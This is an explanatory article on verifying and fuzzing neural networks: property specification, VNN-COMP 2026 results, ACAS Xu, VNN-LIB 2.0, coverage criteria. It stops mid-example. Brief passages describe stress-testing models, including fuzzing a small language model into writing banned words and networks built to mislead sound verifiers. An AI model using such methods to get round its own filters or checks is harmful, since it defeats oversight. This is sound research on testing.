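# Formal verification, symbolic execution and coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks: what each can certify and where each falls short

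## Networks, properties and the three kinds of verdict

Software engineers use formal verification, symbolic execution and coverage-guided fuzzing to look for faults in a program or rule them out. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the program meets a stated requirement. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbolic variables instead of specific values and solves for inputs that reach a chosen part of the code. Coverage-guided fuzzing runs the program on mutated inputs and keeps those that reach code no earlier input reached.

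In 2017 and 2018 several groups applied these methods to neural networks, the trained programs that recognise images or flag malware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of prototype networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a coverage score for networks and used it to search for failures. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied symbolic execution to a classifier of handwritten digits. A proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, but the attempt may run out of time. A search can disprove a property by finding a failure, but finding none does not prove that the property holds.

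### A network as a function

A feed-forward neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and computes another list, one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple activation function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

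z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where z_{i−1} holds the values from the layer before, W_i the weights, b_i the biases, and σ is the activation function. The commonest choice in verification work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A ReLU neuron is "on" when it lets its sum through and "off" when it returns zero. No programmer picks the weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a body of example data.

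A classifier's last layer has one output per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. A small grey image of a handwritten digit goes in as 784 numbers, one per pixel. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this yearly contest's tasks, which involve networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters.

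The running example is a network that anyone can work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

Three inputs show how it behaves.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

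The largest value that y takes anywhere in the square is 2.

### Why ordinary testing has little to hold on to

Most programs contain many if-statements, and a tester can count which branches a set of tests has taken. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies matrices, in the same order whatever the input. Even in a recurrent network, which loops over the words of a sentence, the length of the input fixes the number of iterations before the program starts, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. When one arbitrary test is enough to reach full code coverage, the measure can't help a tester decide when to stop.

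Each neuron in a ReLU network contains a branch. Gopinath and colleagues observed that a ReLU is equivalent to the instruction "if v is positive return v, otherwise return 0", which let them translate a ReLU network into an ordinary program with one such instruction per neuron. A path through that program corresponds to an activation pattern, the record of which ReLU neurons are on or off for one input. In the table above, (1, 0) turns both neurons on, (0.25, −0.75) turns on only the second, and (−1, 0.5) turns on neither. But nobody wrote these branches to distinguish particular cases, so a tester cannot tell what a branch is for by reading it.

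Neural networks also lack a written requirement. Albarghouthi traces program proofs back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short routine computes the factorial of its input. Such a proof needs a definition of the right answer that is independent of the program. The factorial has a definition of this kind, but "this picture shows a cat" does not, which is why people train networks for that task. Testers instead use human labels as their oracle, the means of deciding whether the output for a test input is right. Labels are expensive, and for some tasks they are hard to get even with enough money. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without running it.

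### Properties and counterexamples

What an assessor can still do is write down partial requirements. A property, or specification, is a statement that every input in a given set must produce an output in a given set:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Many authors call the condition on x the precondition and the condition on f(x) the postcondition. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and a single one refutes the property. Two properties of the running example, both with the whole square as X, will do for illustration:

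- Property P: y ≤ 2.5. This is true.
- Property Q: y ≤ 1.9. This is false, and (1, 0) is a counterexample, since its output is 2.

All three rows of the table satisfy P, but that does not prove that P holds on the rest of the square. Two of them also satisfy Q, so a tester who tried only those two would have missed the violation in the third.

Katz and colleagues studied properties of the same form in a real task, aircraft collision avoidance. The networks take in the distance, speeds and angles of two aircraft and score each possible manoeuvre, and the system carries out the one with the lowest score. One property, as Albarghouthi states it, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the network's own aircraft flies at a speed of at least 1,145 and the other flies at no more than 60.

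For classifiers, researchers have mostly studied local robustness: the predicted class must stay the same for all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x0. In the general form,

X = {x : ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε} and Y = {y : y_c > y_j for every class j other than c}

where c is the class that the network predicts at x0 and ‖x − x0‖ measures how far x has moved. The usual measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single input number. Take an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and set ε = 0.1. X then contains every image in which no pixel has moved by more than 0.1, and the property demands one class for all of them.

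Even a network that reads a 7 as a 1 satisfies local robustness around that image if it reads every nearby image as a 1 too. Local robustness also doesn't restrict the network's outputs beyond ε or around any other image. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use a different version, in which the outputs may move by at most a small amount δ when the input moves by at most ε. A network can satisfy one version and fail the other, because outputs may shift a long way without changing which is largest, and a tiny shift can swap two classes that are nearly tied. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are in no data set.

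### Proved, violated, unknown

An attempt to settle a property can end in one of three verdicts. *Proved* means that no input in X breaks the property. *Violated* means that some input does, and the tool should supply it. *Unknown* covers everything else, whether the tool ran out of time, crashed, or used a method that could not decide the property. The competition's task files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means proved and "sat" means violated. A correct answer of either sort earns ten points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

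A tool may answer "unknown" because it ran out of time or because it rejected the task, and more time can help only in the first case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives timings for a set of verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds per task. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, a sign that many of the tools had rejected the task. Timeouts can be rare on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports timeout rates of about 1% for a network that reads digits and 5% for TaxiNet, with a limit of 45 seconds per query.

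A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance with a proof or a counterexample. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute limits that the network's values cannot exceed (bound propagation), and if the limits are too loose, a true property goes unproved. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state. In the running example, a sound but incomplete verifier might answer unknown on P, but it can never answer proved on Q.

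A solver may report "violated" without having a counterexample. Liu and colleagues point out that this can happen when a solver works with an overestimate of the possible outputs, and the overestimate extends outside Y but the true outputs do not. The competition's organisers guard against this by running every submitted input through a fixed reference program and checking the result. Soundness is also limited, because it usually concerns the network as a function on real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks built to exploit that difference, which cause every sound verifier known to the researchers to give wrong verdicts.

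Falsification means searching for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. The 2026 competition results suggest that it is much easier than proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs a quick search for counterexamples, then tries quickly computed bounds and returns "unknown" if they do not suffice. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and 1,982. The winner had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not, so the method does not explain the whole gap, but hardware alone would hardly make the gap so much wider for proofs than for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN still left 209 of the 3,373 instances without a correct answer.

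Another entrant, SobolBox, reports "unsat" without proving it. It samples inputs, estimates the range of the outputs from those samples, and reports "unsat" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues still credit it with 204 of them, since under the rules a claim of proof stands unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. An assessor therefore needs to know how a tool reached an "unsat" verdict.

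### What each method takes and returns

A verifier takes a network, a property and a time limit. The network usually comes as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the property as a separate file in a query language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the two are kept separate so that the verifier can check the model file that people deploy instead of a re-encoded copy. The verifier returns proved, violated with a counterexample, or unknown. A proved verdict from a sound verifier covers every input in X, including those that nobody would have thought to test. It does not cover inputs outside X or requirements that the property leaves out.

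Symbolic execution treats the network as a program and starts from a concrete input and a specification of which input values may change and by how much. It collects the path condition, which is the set of constraints on the input that make the program follow one particular path. A constraint solver then searches for an input that meets these constraints and produces a different output, and either returns one or reports that the path has none. Gopinath and colleagues let one pixel vary in an image of a 3, and the solver found that turning it black made the network classify the image as an 8. Concolic testing, a variant guided by ordinary runs on concrete inputs, explores one path after another. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that returns either a changed input, confirmed by running the original model, or nothing.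 The paper states that the tool is "not a verifier". Ruling out one path does not rule out the others, and a large network has far too many paths to try them all.

A fuzzer takes a network, a set of starting inputs called seeds, a set of mutations, and a coverage criterion, a rule that scores how much of the network's internal behaviour a test set has exercised. It returns the failures it found and usually a coverage score. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026), the user also supplies an explicit property, and the fuzzer moves every mutated input back inside X, so each failure is a counterexample in the strict sense. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) does not use a written X. It starts from images that the network classifies correctly, adds fog, rain or blur or changes the brightness, and counts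 every misclassified result as a failure. The original image's label serves as the oracle, which is reliable only if the mutation has not changed what the picture shows. On the running example, a fuzzer given Q has a fair chance of testing a point near (1, 0). Given P, it would run until its time was up and return an empty list of failures with a coverage score, as it would for a false property whose counterexamples it had missed.

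## Writing down the property to be checked

A requirement for a network usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language, such as "do not report that the way is clear while another aircraft is flying straight at this one". Verifiers cannot accept such a sentence, so somebody has to choose the numbers that stand for "straight at", decide which outputs count as reporting a clear way, and write both down as limits on the network's inputs and outputs. A proof covers only those limits, and people must judge whether they capture the original requirement because no tool checks this.

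### ACAS Xu

The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 belong to ACAS Xu, a system that issues horizontal turn advisories for unmanned aircraft (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*). Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right".

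Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, which is tiny by current standards. There are 45 because the choice of network depends on two further quantities, which are not inputs. MathWorks lists nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and five for the previous advisory.

The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the properties. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine of them, while the competition checks ten, four on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The sentence about the oncoming aircraft is a paraphrase of Property 3. As a formula, the earlier property on distant aircraft reads:

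for all ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int in the network's input range:
if ρ ≥ 55,947 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then s_clear < 1,500

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the two angles, v_own and v_int are the speeds of the network's own aircraft and the other aircraft, and s_clear is the score for "clear of conflict". The condition does not restrict the angles, so the property covers every direction.

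The formula captures only part of the intended requirement, which is roughly that the network should not give a bad score to doing nothing when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It does not apply at 55,900 feet. It also limits only the score for clear of conflict, while the system acts on the lowest of five scores. If clear of conflict scored 1,400 and strong left had the lowest score, 1,300, the property would hold, but the aircraft would still turn hard left to avoid another one some 17 kilometres away. The formula also covers only a single decision, while safety depends on a series of them.

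Unit conversion is another source of mistakes, because the networks take rescaled inputs and the writer has to convert every limit. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives rescaled limits for one set of ACAS Xu inputs: 0.45 to 0.5 for the own aircraft's speed and −0.5 to −0.45 for the other's. The 0.45 and −0.45 match the 1,145 and 60 above if the first speed runs from 100 to 1,200 and the second from 0 to 1,200. A formula with a wrongly converted limit would still be well-formed but would describe the wrong flights, and a verifier might well prove it.

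### Other kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues call properties like these domain-specific because they depend on what the inputs mean. Local robustness, which they class as geometric, can be specified without that knowledge, which helps explain why it is so common. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition include several other types of property.

*Bounded prediction error.* A learned index is a network that predicts where a record lies in a sorted table. The specification is a list of paired input and output intervals, and the network must map every input in an input interval into the matching output interval. The original design has several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction decides which one runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle that switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. The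 verification results therefore apply to this replacement, not to the original design.

*Monotonicity.* The same benchmark, NN4Sys, also includes a network that estimates how many records a database query will match. A query for people aged 20 to 40 cannot match fewer records than one for people aged 25 to 35, so the estimate should not fall when the query widens. This property compares the outputs of two runs, so a limit on a single output cannot express it.

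A generative model can replace a formula in defining the input set X. Shear, which slants an image sideways, changes many pixels by a large amount, so a small ε-ball around the upright image does not contain the slanted one. The benchmark on real-world distribution shifts therefore joins two networks. The first is a generative model that takes a handwritten digit and a short code and produces a distorted version, and the second classifies the result. In each instance the digit is fixed and the code ranges over a ball centred on the average distortion for that digit. The property requires the right class for every image that the model generates from those codes. Slanted digits that the model cannot generate lie outside X.

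The safeNLP benchmark concerns small networks that could screen the questions people put to a chatbot. One network looks for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another works on medical queries. Words can't be shifted by a small numerical amount ε, so the benchmark's proposers built a box that stands for paraphrases of a sentence. They took a sentence of the positive class and generated variants of it, some with altered characters or words and some rewritten by Vicuna, a language model. Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, converted each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the points, bounded by their lowest and highest values in each coordinate. The property requires the classifier to put every point of the box in the positive class.

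α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, settled every instance in the benchmarks above:

| Benchmark | What must hold for every allowed input | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | the properties of the collision avoidance networks | 139 | 47 |
| NN4Sys | error bounds and monotonicity | 194 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | the right class for every generated image | 64 | 8 |
| safeNLP | the positive class throughout the box | 418 | 662 |

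The safeNLP proposers had trained the networks to resist attacks inside these same boxes, yet 61% of the instances still failed.

### What VNN-LIB can express

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, assumed one network with one input and one output, so people checking monotonicity first merged two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then cannot reuse the bounds it computed for one copy on the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the file that runs.

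Benchmark proposers altered networks for similar reasons. In a benchmark on an aircraft taxiing controller, the permitted output depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer, where a query could refer to them. In another, on power grids, the proposers built the sines and cosines of the physical constraints into the network because the language has no trigonometric functions.

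Matthew Daggitt announced the release of version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. A query now declares one or more networks and then lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. The query below, which omits the opening version line, tests whether the running example is monotone in x2 by checking whether y can fall when x2 rises and x1 stays fixed.

```
(declare-network f
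  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] -1.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== C[0] A[0]))
(assert (and (>= C[1] A[1]) (<= C[1] 1.0)))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

Indices start from zero, so A[0] is x1 and A[1] is x2 in the first run. The line with equal-to declares that g is the same model file as f, so a solver can share work between the two runs. The last line requires the second run's output to be smaller. With x1 = 0, moving x2 from −1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, which is a counterexample. The corresponding query for x1 has no counterexample, since raising x1 raises both of the sums fed to the neurons.

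Version 2.0 adds several other things:

- The keyword isomorphic-to declares a network with the same structure and different weights. An assessor can use it to ask whether a network still behaves the same after retraining, or after someone has stored its weights in fewer bits.
- A query can constrain values inside a network, and can handle a network that takes, say, an image together with a list of facts about it.
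- Every variable has a number type. By choosing "real", as above, the author permits the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs.

The new version spread quickly. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track had a 2.0 file, and four of the six in the extended track had only a 2.0 file. But the language still has no trigonometric functions, and users still have to negate the property by hand because a query describes the counterexample. Local robustness requires the correct class to beat every other class, so the query must ask for an input on which *some* other class scores at least as high. Writing "and" instead of "or" asks for an input on which *all* the other classes do. Such inputs are much rarer, so the solver will often report "unsat" for a network that is not robust.

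Mistakes like this are hard to spot by reading. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for an image classifier that takes one line to write in mathematics and a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB 1.0. They recommend writing specifications in a higher-level language and leaving the translation to a compiler. Two prototypes exist, CAISAR and Vehicle, and both can also load the data set around which the user wants to state the property.

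### When "violated" is hard to read

The 2026 competition included a monotonicity benchmark of 50 instances built from ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, and a fifth found counterexamples to 47. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark when they wrote their report, so they do not specify which input should raise or lower which score, or over what range. Without those details, the results are not enough to conclude that the collision avoidance networks behave erratically.

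A counterexample shows a defect only if the network ought to satisfy the property. The running example is not monotone in x2, but that is no defect, because the function gives the same output for x2 and −x2 and so could be monotone in x2 only if x2 had no effect. A requirement can also be reasonable and the formula too strict. Suppose that the score for clear of conflict ought to get worse as the other aircraft comes closer. A trained network may follow that trend except for one dip in the fourth decimal place, and that dip is a counterexample. A more useful formula might allow dips of up to some δ, but someone would then have to justify δ. If 50 out of 50 instances fail, the cause may be the networks, the choice of property, or proposers who picked instances they expected to fail.

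### What the input set misses and what it adds

With ACAS Xu, the engineers could at least name the quantities that matter, but they cannot do this for a camera. To prove that a car never overlooks a pedestrian, X would have to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images.

The problem extends to the whole set of inputs that a network will meet in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually replace it with small regions around the training examples. Limited properties can still be specified. One from the 2026 competition requires that, when an image changes within set limits, at least one of an object detector's bounding boxes still predicts the same object with enough confidence. A detector that loses the object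 violates this property, but one that adds objects that are not there can still satisfy it.

The safeNLP boxes miss some inputs and include others that do not exist. Each box has 30 dimensions and is determined by at most 60 of the generated variants, those with the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. But it has 2^30 corners, more than a billion. In two dimensions, for example, the smallest box around variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), where there may be no sentence.

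A counterexample from safeNLP is thus a list of 30 numbers, and an assessor still has to find out whether any sentence produces it, so the 662 violations cannot be counted as 662 questions that the filters misread. The proofs may also leave out real questions, because a paraphrase that the generator never produced may fall outside the box. Generating more paraphrases helps, but it can only enlarge the box, and a larger box contains more points that no sentence produces and is harder to verify.

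An ε-ball also has both faults. One benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, uses ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole picture by two steps takes it out of the ball, although hardly anyone would notice the change. The ball also contains countless speckled patterns that no change of light would cause. A larger ε soon stops making sense. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image lies within ε of every possible image, so two test images of different classes cannot both be robust.

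Some benchmark proposers start from a physical change instead. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a robot's camera that shifts or turns slightly. Its proposers computed the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and used the resulting box as X. The box allows every combination of those values, so it includes images that no camera position would give. A proof over the box still covers the real movement, but a violation may occur only at an image the camera could not produce. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and a robot's camera will surely shake by more than that.

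### Robustness away from the test points

Since local robustness covers only the surroundings of chosen inputs, the obvious remedy is to require the same class for every pair of nearby inputs, wherever they lie:

for all x, x′ in the input space: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

Athavale and colleagues point out that no useful classifier satisfies this property. Any network that uses two classes has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

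They therefore restrict the requirement to inputs on which the network is confident. The confidence is the largest of the softmax values, which turn the outputs y_1, y_2, … into positive numbers that sum to 1:

conf(x) = e^{y_c} / (e^{y_1} + e^{y_2} + …), where c is the predicted class

An earlier version of the property, introduced by some of the same researchers, requires that if the network classifies x with confidence above a threshold τ, every x′ within ε of x gets the same class. The 2026 paper adds a weaker, symmetric version, which forbids a change of class only if the confidence exceeds τ at both x and x′. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, as a cat with 60% confidence. With τ at 80%, this violates the earlier version but not the symmetric one. The paper justifies the weaker version by arguing that a sensible system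 would refer the 60% result to a person. The safety case then depends partly on that manual check, so an assessor should confirm that it exists.

A one-input network from the paper illustrates the difference. Its two outputs are x and 0, so it predicts the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 away from zero. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds, because confident inputs of different classes are at least 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart. The earlier version fails, because the network predicts the first class at x = 1.1 with confidence just above 0.75 but predicts the second at x′ = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away.

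Proofs of this kind are much harder than local ones because they must cover pairs of inputs across a large region. The earlier tool handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. The new one, TwoSafe, handled a 500-neuron network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, each between −1 and 1. For changes of up to 0.001 per reading and τ = 0.6, TwoSafe proved even the stricter version within seconds. For changes of up to 0.01, it found a counterexample to the symmetric version at τ = 0.6 and proved that version at τ = 0.9.

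The "global" proofs on ACAS Xu cover only one network and one box of inputs, the same rescaled corner as before, in which the own aircraft is very fast and the other very slow. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* instead splits the whole space of valid inputs into small boxes and checks each one locally. This is feasible with five inputs, since ten slices per input give 100,000 boxes, but slicing a 784-pixel digit the same way would give 10^784. Even with five inputs, a box that contains a boundary between two advisories will fail a check that the class is constant across the box, however thin the slices are.

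## Running a coverage-guided fuzzing campaign

Once an assessor has written a property down, the cheapest next step is to search for a counterexample. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, took coverage-guided fuzzing over from tools for ordinary programs, such as AFL and libFuzzer, and adapted it to networks. Most fuzzers for networks run some version of this loop:

1. Choose a set of starting inputs, the seeds, and put them in a pool called the corpus.
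2. Pick an input from the corpus.
3. Mutate it, for example by adding noise or turning the image a few degrees.
4. Run the network on the mutant and record the output and some of the activations inside the network.
5. Consult the oracle. If the output is wrong, save the mutant as a failure.
6. Compare the activations with those of earlier inputs. If the mutant adds coverage, put it in the corpus. Otherwise discard it.
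7. Return to step 2 until the time or the number of iterations runs out.

Plain random testing has no step 6. It mutates only the original seeds, so every test is one mutation away from a seed. A fuzzer also mutates earlier mutants, so many small changes can add up to an input that no single mutation would produce.

### Picking seeds

Vekariya and colleagues compared three rules for step 2. They tested each rule with seven coverage criteria on four image datasets, for a total of 84 set-ups, and ran each set-up for 15,000 iterations. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The seeds were all the correctly classified test images, ranging from 7,400 for CIFAR-100 to 24,166 for SVHN.

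The TensorFuzz rule favours inputs that joined the corpus recently, on the theory that they are the likeliest to lead somewhere new. In the original version, the chance of picking input k at time t is

e^(t_k − t) / Σ_j e^(t_j − t)

where t_k is the time at which input k joined. If the corpus gains one input per unit of time, the newest one gets about 63% of the picks. The version in the comparison draws instead from the five newest inputs and one random one.

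*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) favours inputs that the fuzzer has seldom used. The chance of picking an input falls in proportion to the number of times the fuzzer has already mutated it, down to a fixed minimum. But each mutant starts with a fresh count, so the descendants of one productive image can still crowd out the rest. Vekariya and colleagues therefore proposed Equalized Sampling, which adds up the mutations for each original seed and skips a seed once its total reaches 100.

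Vekariya and colleagues measured seed use, the share of the original seeds that led to at least one failure. Equalized Sampling averaged 77.58%, the DeepHunter rule 64.61% and the TensorFuzz rule 6.99%. On SVHN the first two practically tied, at 48.82% and 48.10%. The researchers suspect that many SVHN images produce no new coverage, but the budget may explain the result. If each iteration picks one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds. A seed whose mutants all pass also counts as unused, so a fuzzer would score badly on a very robust network however evenly it sampled the seeds.

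### Mutations and the oracle problem

A fuzzer for ordinary programs can flip random bits in a file and check for a crash. A neural network rarely crashes, because it returns an answer for any input of the right shape. The mutated input also has no label, so the fuzzer needs another way to detect wrong answers. Testers call this the oracle problem.

Fuzzers for images usually reuse the seed's label and so need mutations that keep it valid. DeepHunter uses eight: changes of contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and small translations, scalings, shears and rotations. Each is harmless in a small dose, but the doses accumulate, and enough small rotations turn a 6 into a 9. Xie and colleagues therefore allow at most one geometric change between a seed and any of its descendants. The other changes may repeat, but the fuzzer accepts a mutant only if

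L0 < α · (number of pixels), or L∞ < β · 255

where L0 is the number of pixels that have changed and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, on the 255-step brightness scale. Both count from the seed as it looked after its geometric change, because otherwise the pixels would not line up. For a digit of 784 pixels, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the mutations may change up to 15 pixels by any amount or all of them by up to 50 steps. The rule is a heuristic. Fifteen black pixels in a row could draw the bar that turns a 1 into a 7, although random noise is unlikely to put them there.

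Vekariya and colleagues dropped such limits because fog or rain changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot. Their mutants look more like what a camera records on the road, but nothing in the loop stops a mutant from becoming unreadable. An assessor should look at a sample of the failing images from either type of fuzzer before relying on the failure count.

Pei and colleagues avoided labels by running several networks trained for the same task. If one network classifies an image as a face and the others classify it as a car, at least one of them is wrong. Their tool, DeepXplore, changes a seed by gradient ascent rather than at random: it computes how a score would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The score is

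Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here c is the class that all the networks assigned to the seed, F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in that class, j is one network picked at random, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. Raising the first two terms pushes network j to disagree with the others, and raising the last one increases coverage. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms. Running on a laptop, DeepXplore found an average of one input per second on which the networks disagreed, across 15 networks.

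Networks that learned from similar data can make the same mistake, and an oracle that checks only whether they agree will miss it. A comparison is easier to interpret when one model is a compressed copy of the other, for example with its weights stored in fewer bits to fit on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow converted a digit classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched for disagreements among images in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.4, and found one for 70% of the seeds it tried. The same number of unguided random mutations found none. Comparing the two versions shows only whether compression changed the network's behaviour, not whether either version is right.

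A written property, such as those Zhang and Sui use, needs neither a label nor a second model. Some basic properties should hold for any input. For example, a network should never return NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless loss calculation that could produce NaNs, although no image in the dataset triggered one. TensorFuzz found a NaN in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Odena and Goodfellow also fuzzed a small language model for 24 hours, looking for opening text that would make it write one of ten banned words. TensorFuzz got the model to write six of the words, and random search got it to write one.

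These comparisons strongly favour fuzzing, but two of the targets were tiny and one was built to fail. They also don't show why fuzzing did better. If the random search mutated only the original seeds, the fuzzer's advantage may have come from keeping mutants at all rather than from using coverage to choose which to keep.

When the property is explicit, the fuzzer can choose mutations that push towards violating it. Half of Zhang and Sui's mutations follow the gradient, and the rest add random noise or push values towards the limits of X. In the running example, Property Q requires y ≤ 1.9. At the starting point (0.25, −0.75), only the second neuron is on and y = x1 − x2, so the gradient points towards larger x1 and smaller x2. With steps of 0.1 in each coordinate and clipping at the edge of the square, the seventh step reaches (0.95, −1), where y = 1.95 and Q fails. At (−1, 0.5), both neurons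 are off and the gradient is zero, so a search that only follows the gradient never leaves that point.

### Coverage criteria

Step 6 needs a rule for what counts as new. The oldest is the neuron coverage of DeepXplore:

NCov(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

T is the set of test inputs and t is a threshold that the tester picks. (The formula in the DeepXplore paper requires the output to exceed t on every input, but the paper's text describes the version above.) Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random test images activate close to 100% of the neurons in a digit classifier. After that, a fuzzer guided by this criterion would keep few, if any, new inputs.

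Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low_n and high_n. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNCov(T, k) = (sections that at least one input in T reaches, over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

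Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the range:

NBCov(T) = (neurons that some input drives above high_n + neurons that some input drives below low_n) / (2 × number of neurons)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper side.

Both formulas can limit the maximum score to below 100%. Each input gives a neuron one value, which falls in at most one of its k sections, so n inputs can score at most n/k. Ma and colleagues report 13.5% for 5,000 photographs on VGG-19, a large image classifier, with k = 10,000, where the maximum possible score was 50%. For boundary coverage, the limit arises in ReLU networks. If a neuron switched off at least once on the training data, its lowest recorded output is zero, and no input can push it lower. When this is true of every neuron, the score cannot exceed 50%.

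TensorFuzz ignores individual neurons and compares whole patterns of activation. Write a(x) for the list of activations that input x produces in a chosen layer, often the last one. The fuzzer keeps x if

‖a(x) − a(c)‖ > L for every c in the corpus

that is, if x lands farther than a distance L from everything the fuzzer has stored. An approximate search for the nearest neighbour makes the check fast. The method works for any type of network, but it produces a count of distinct patterns and no percentage, so it cannot tell a tester how much remains.

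The running example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose the training data came from the smaller square between −0.8 and 0.8, so that each neuron's recorded range runs from 0 to 1.6, and let t = 0, k = 4 and L = 0.5. Four inputs arrive in order, and each row gives the coverage so far:

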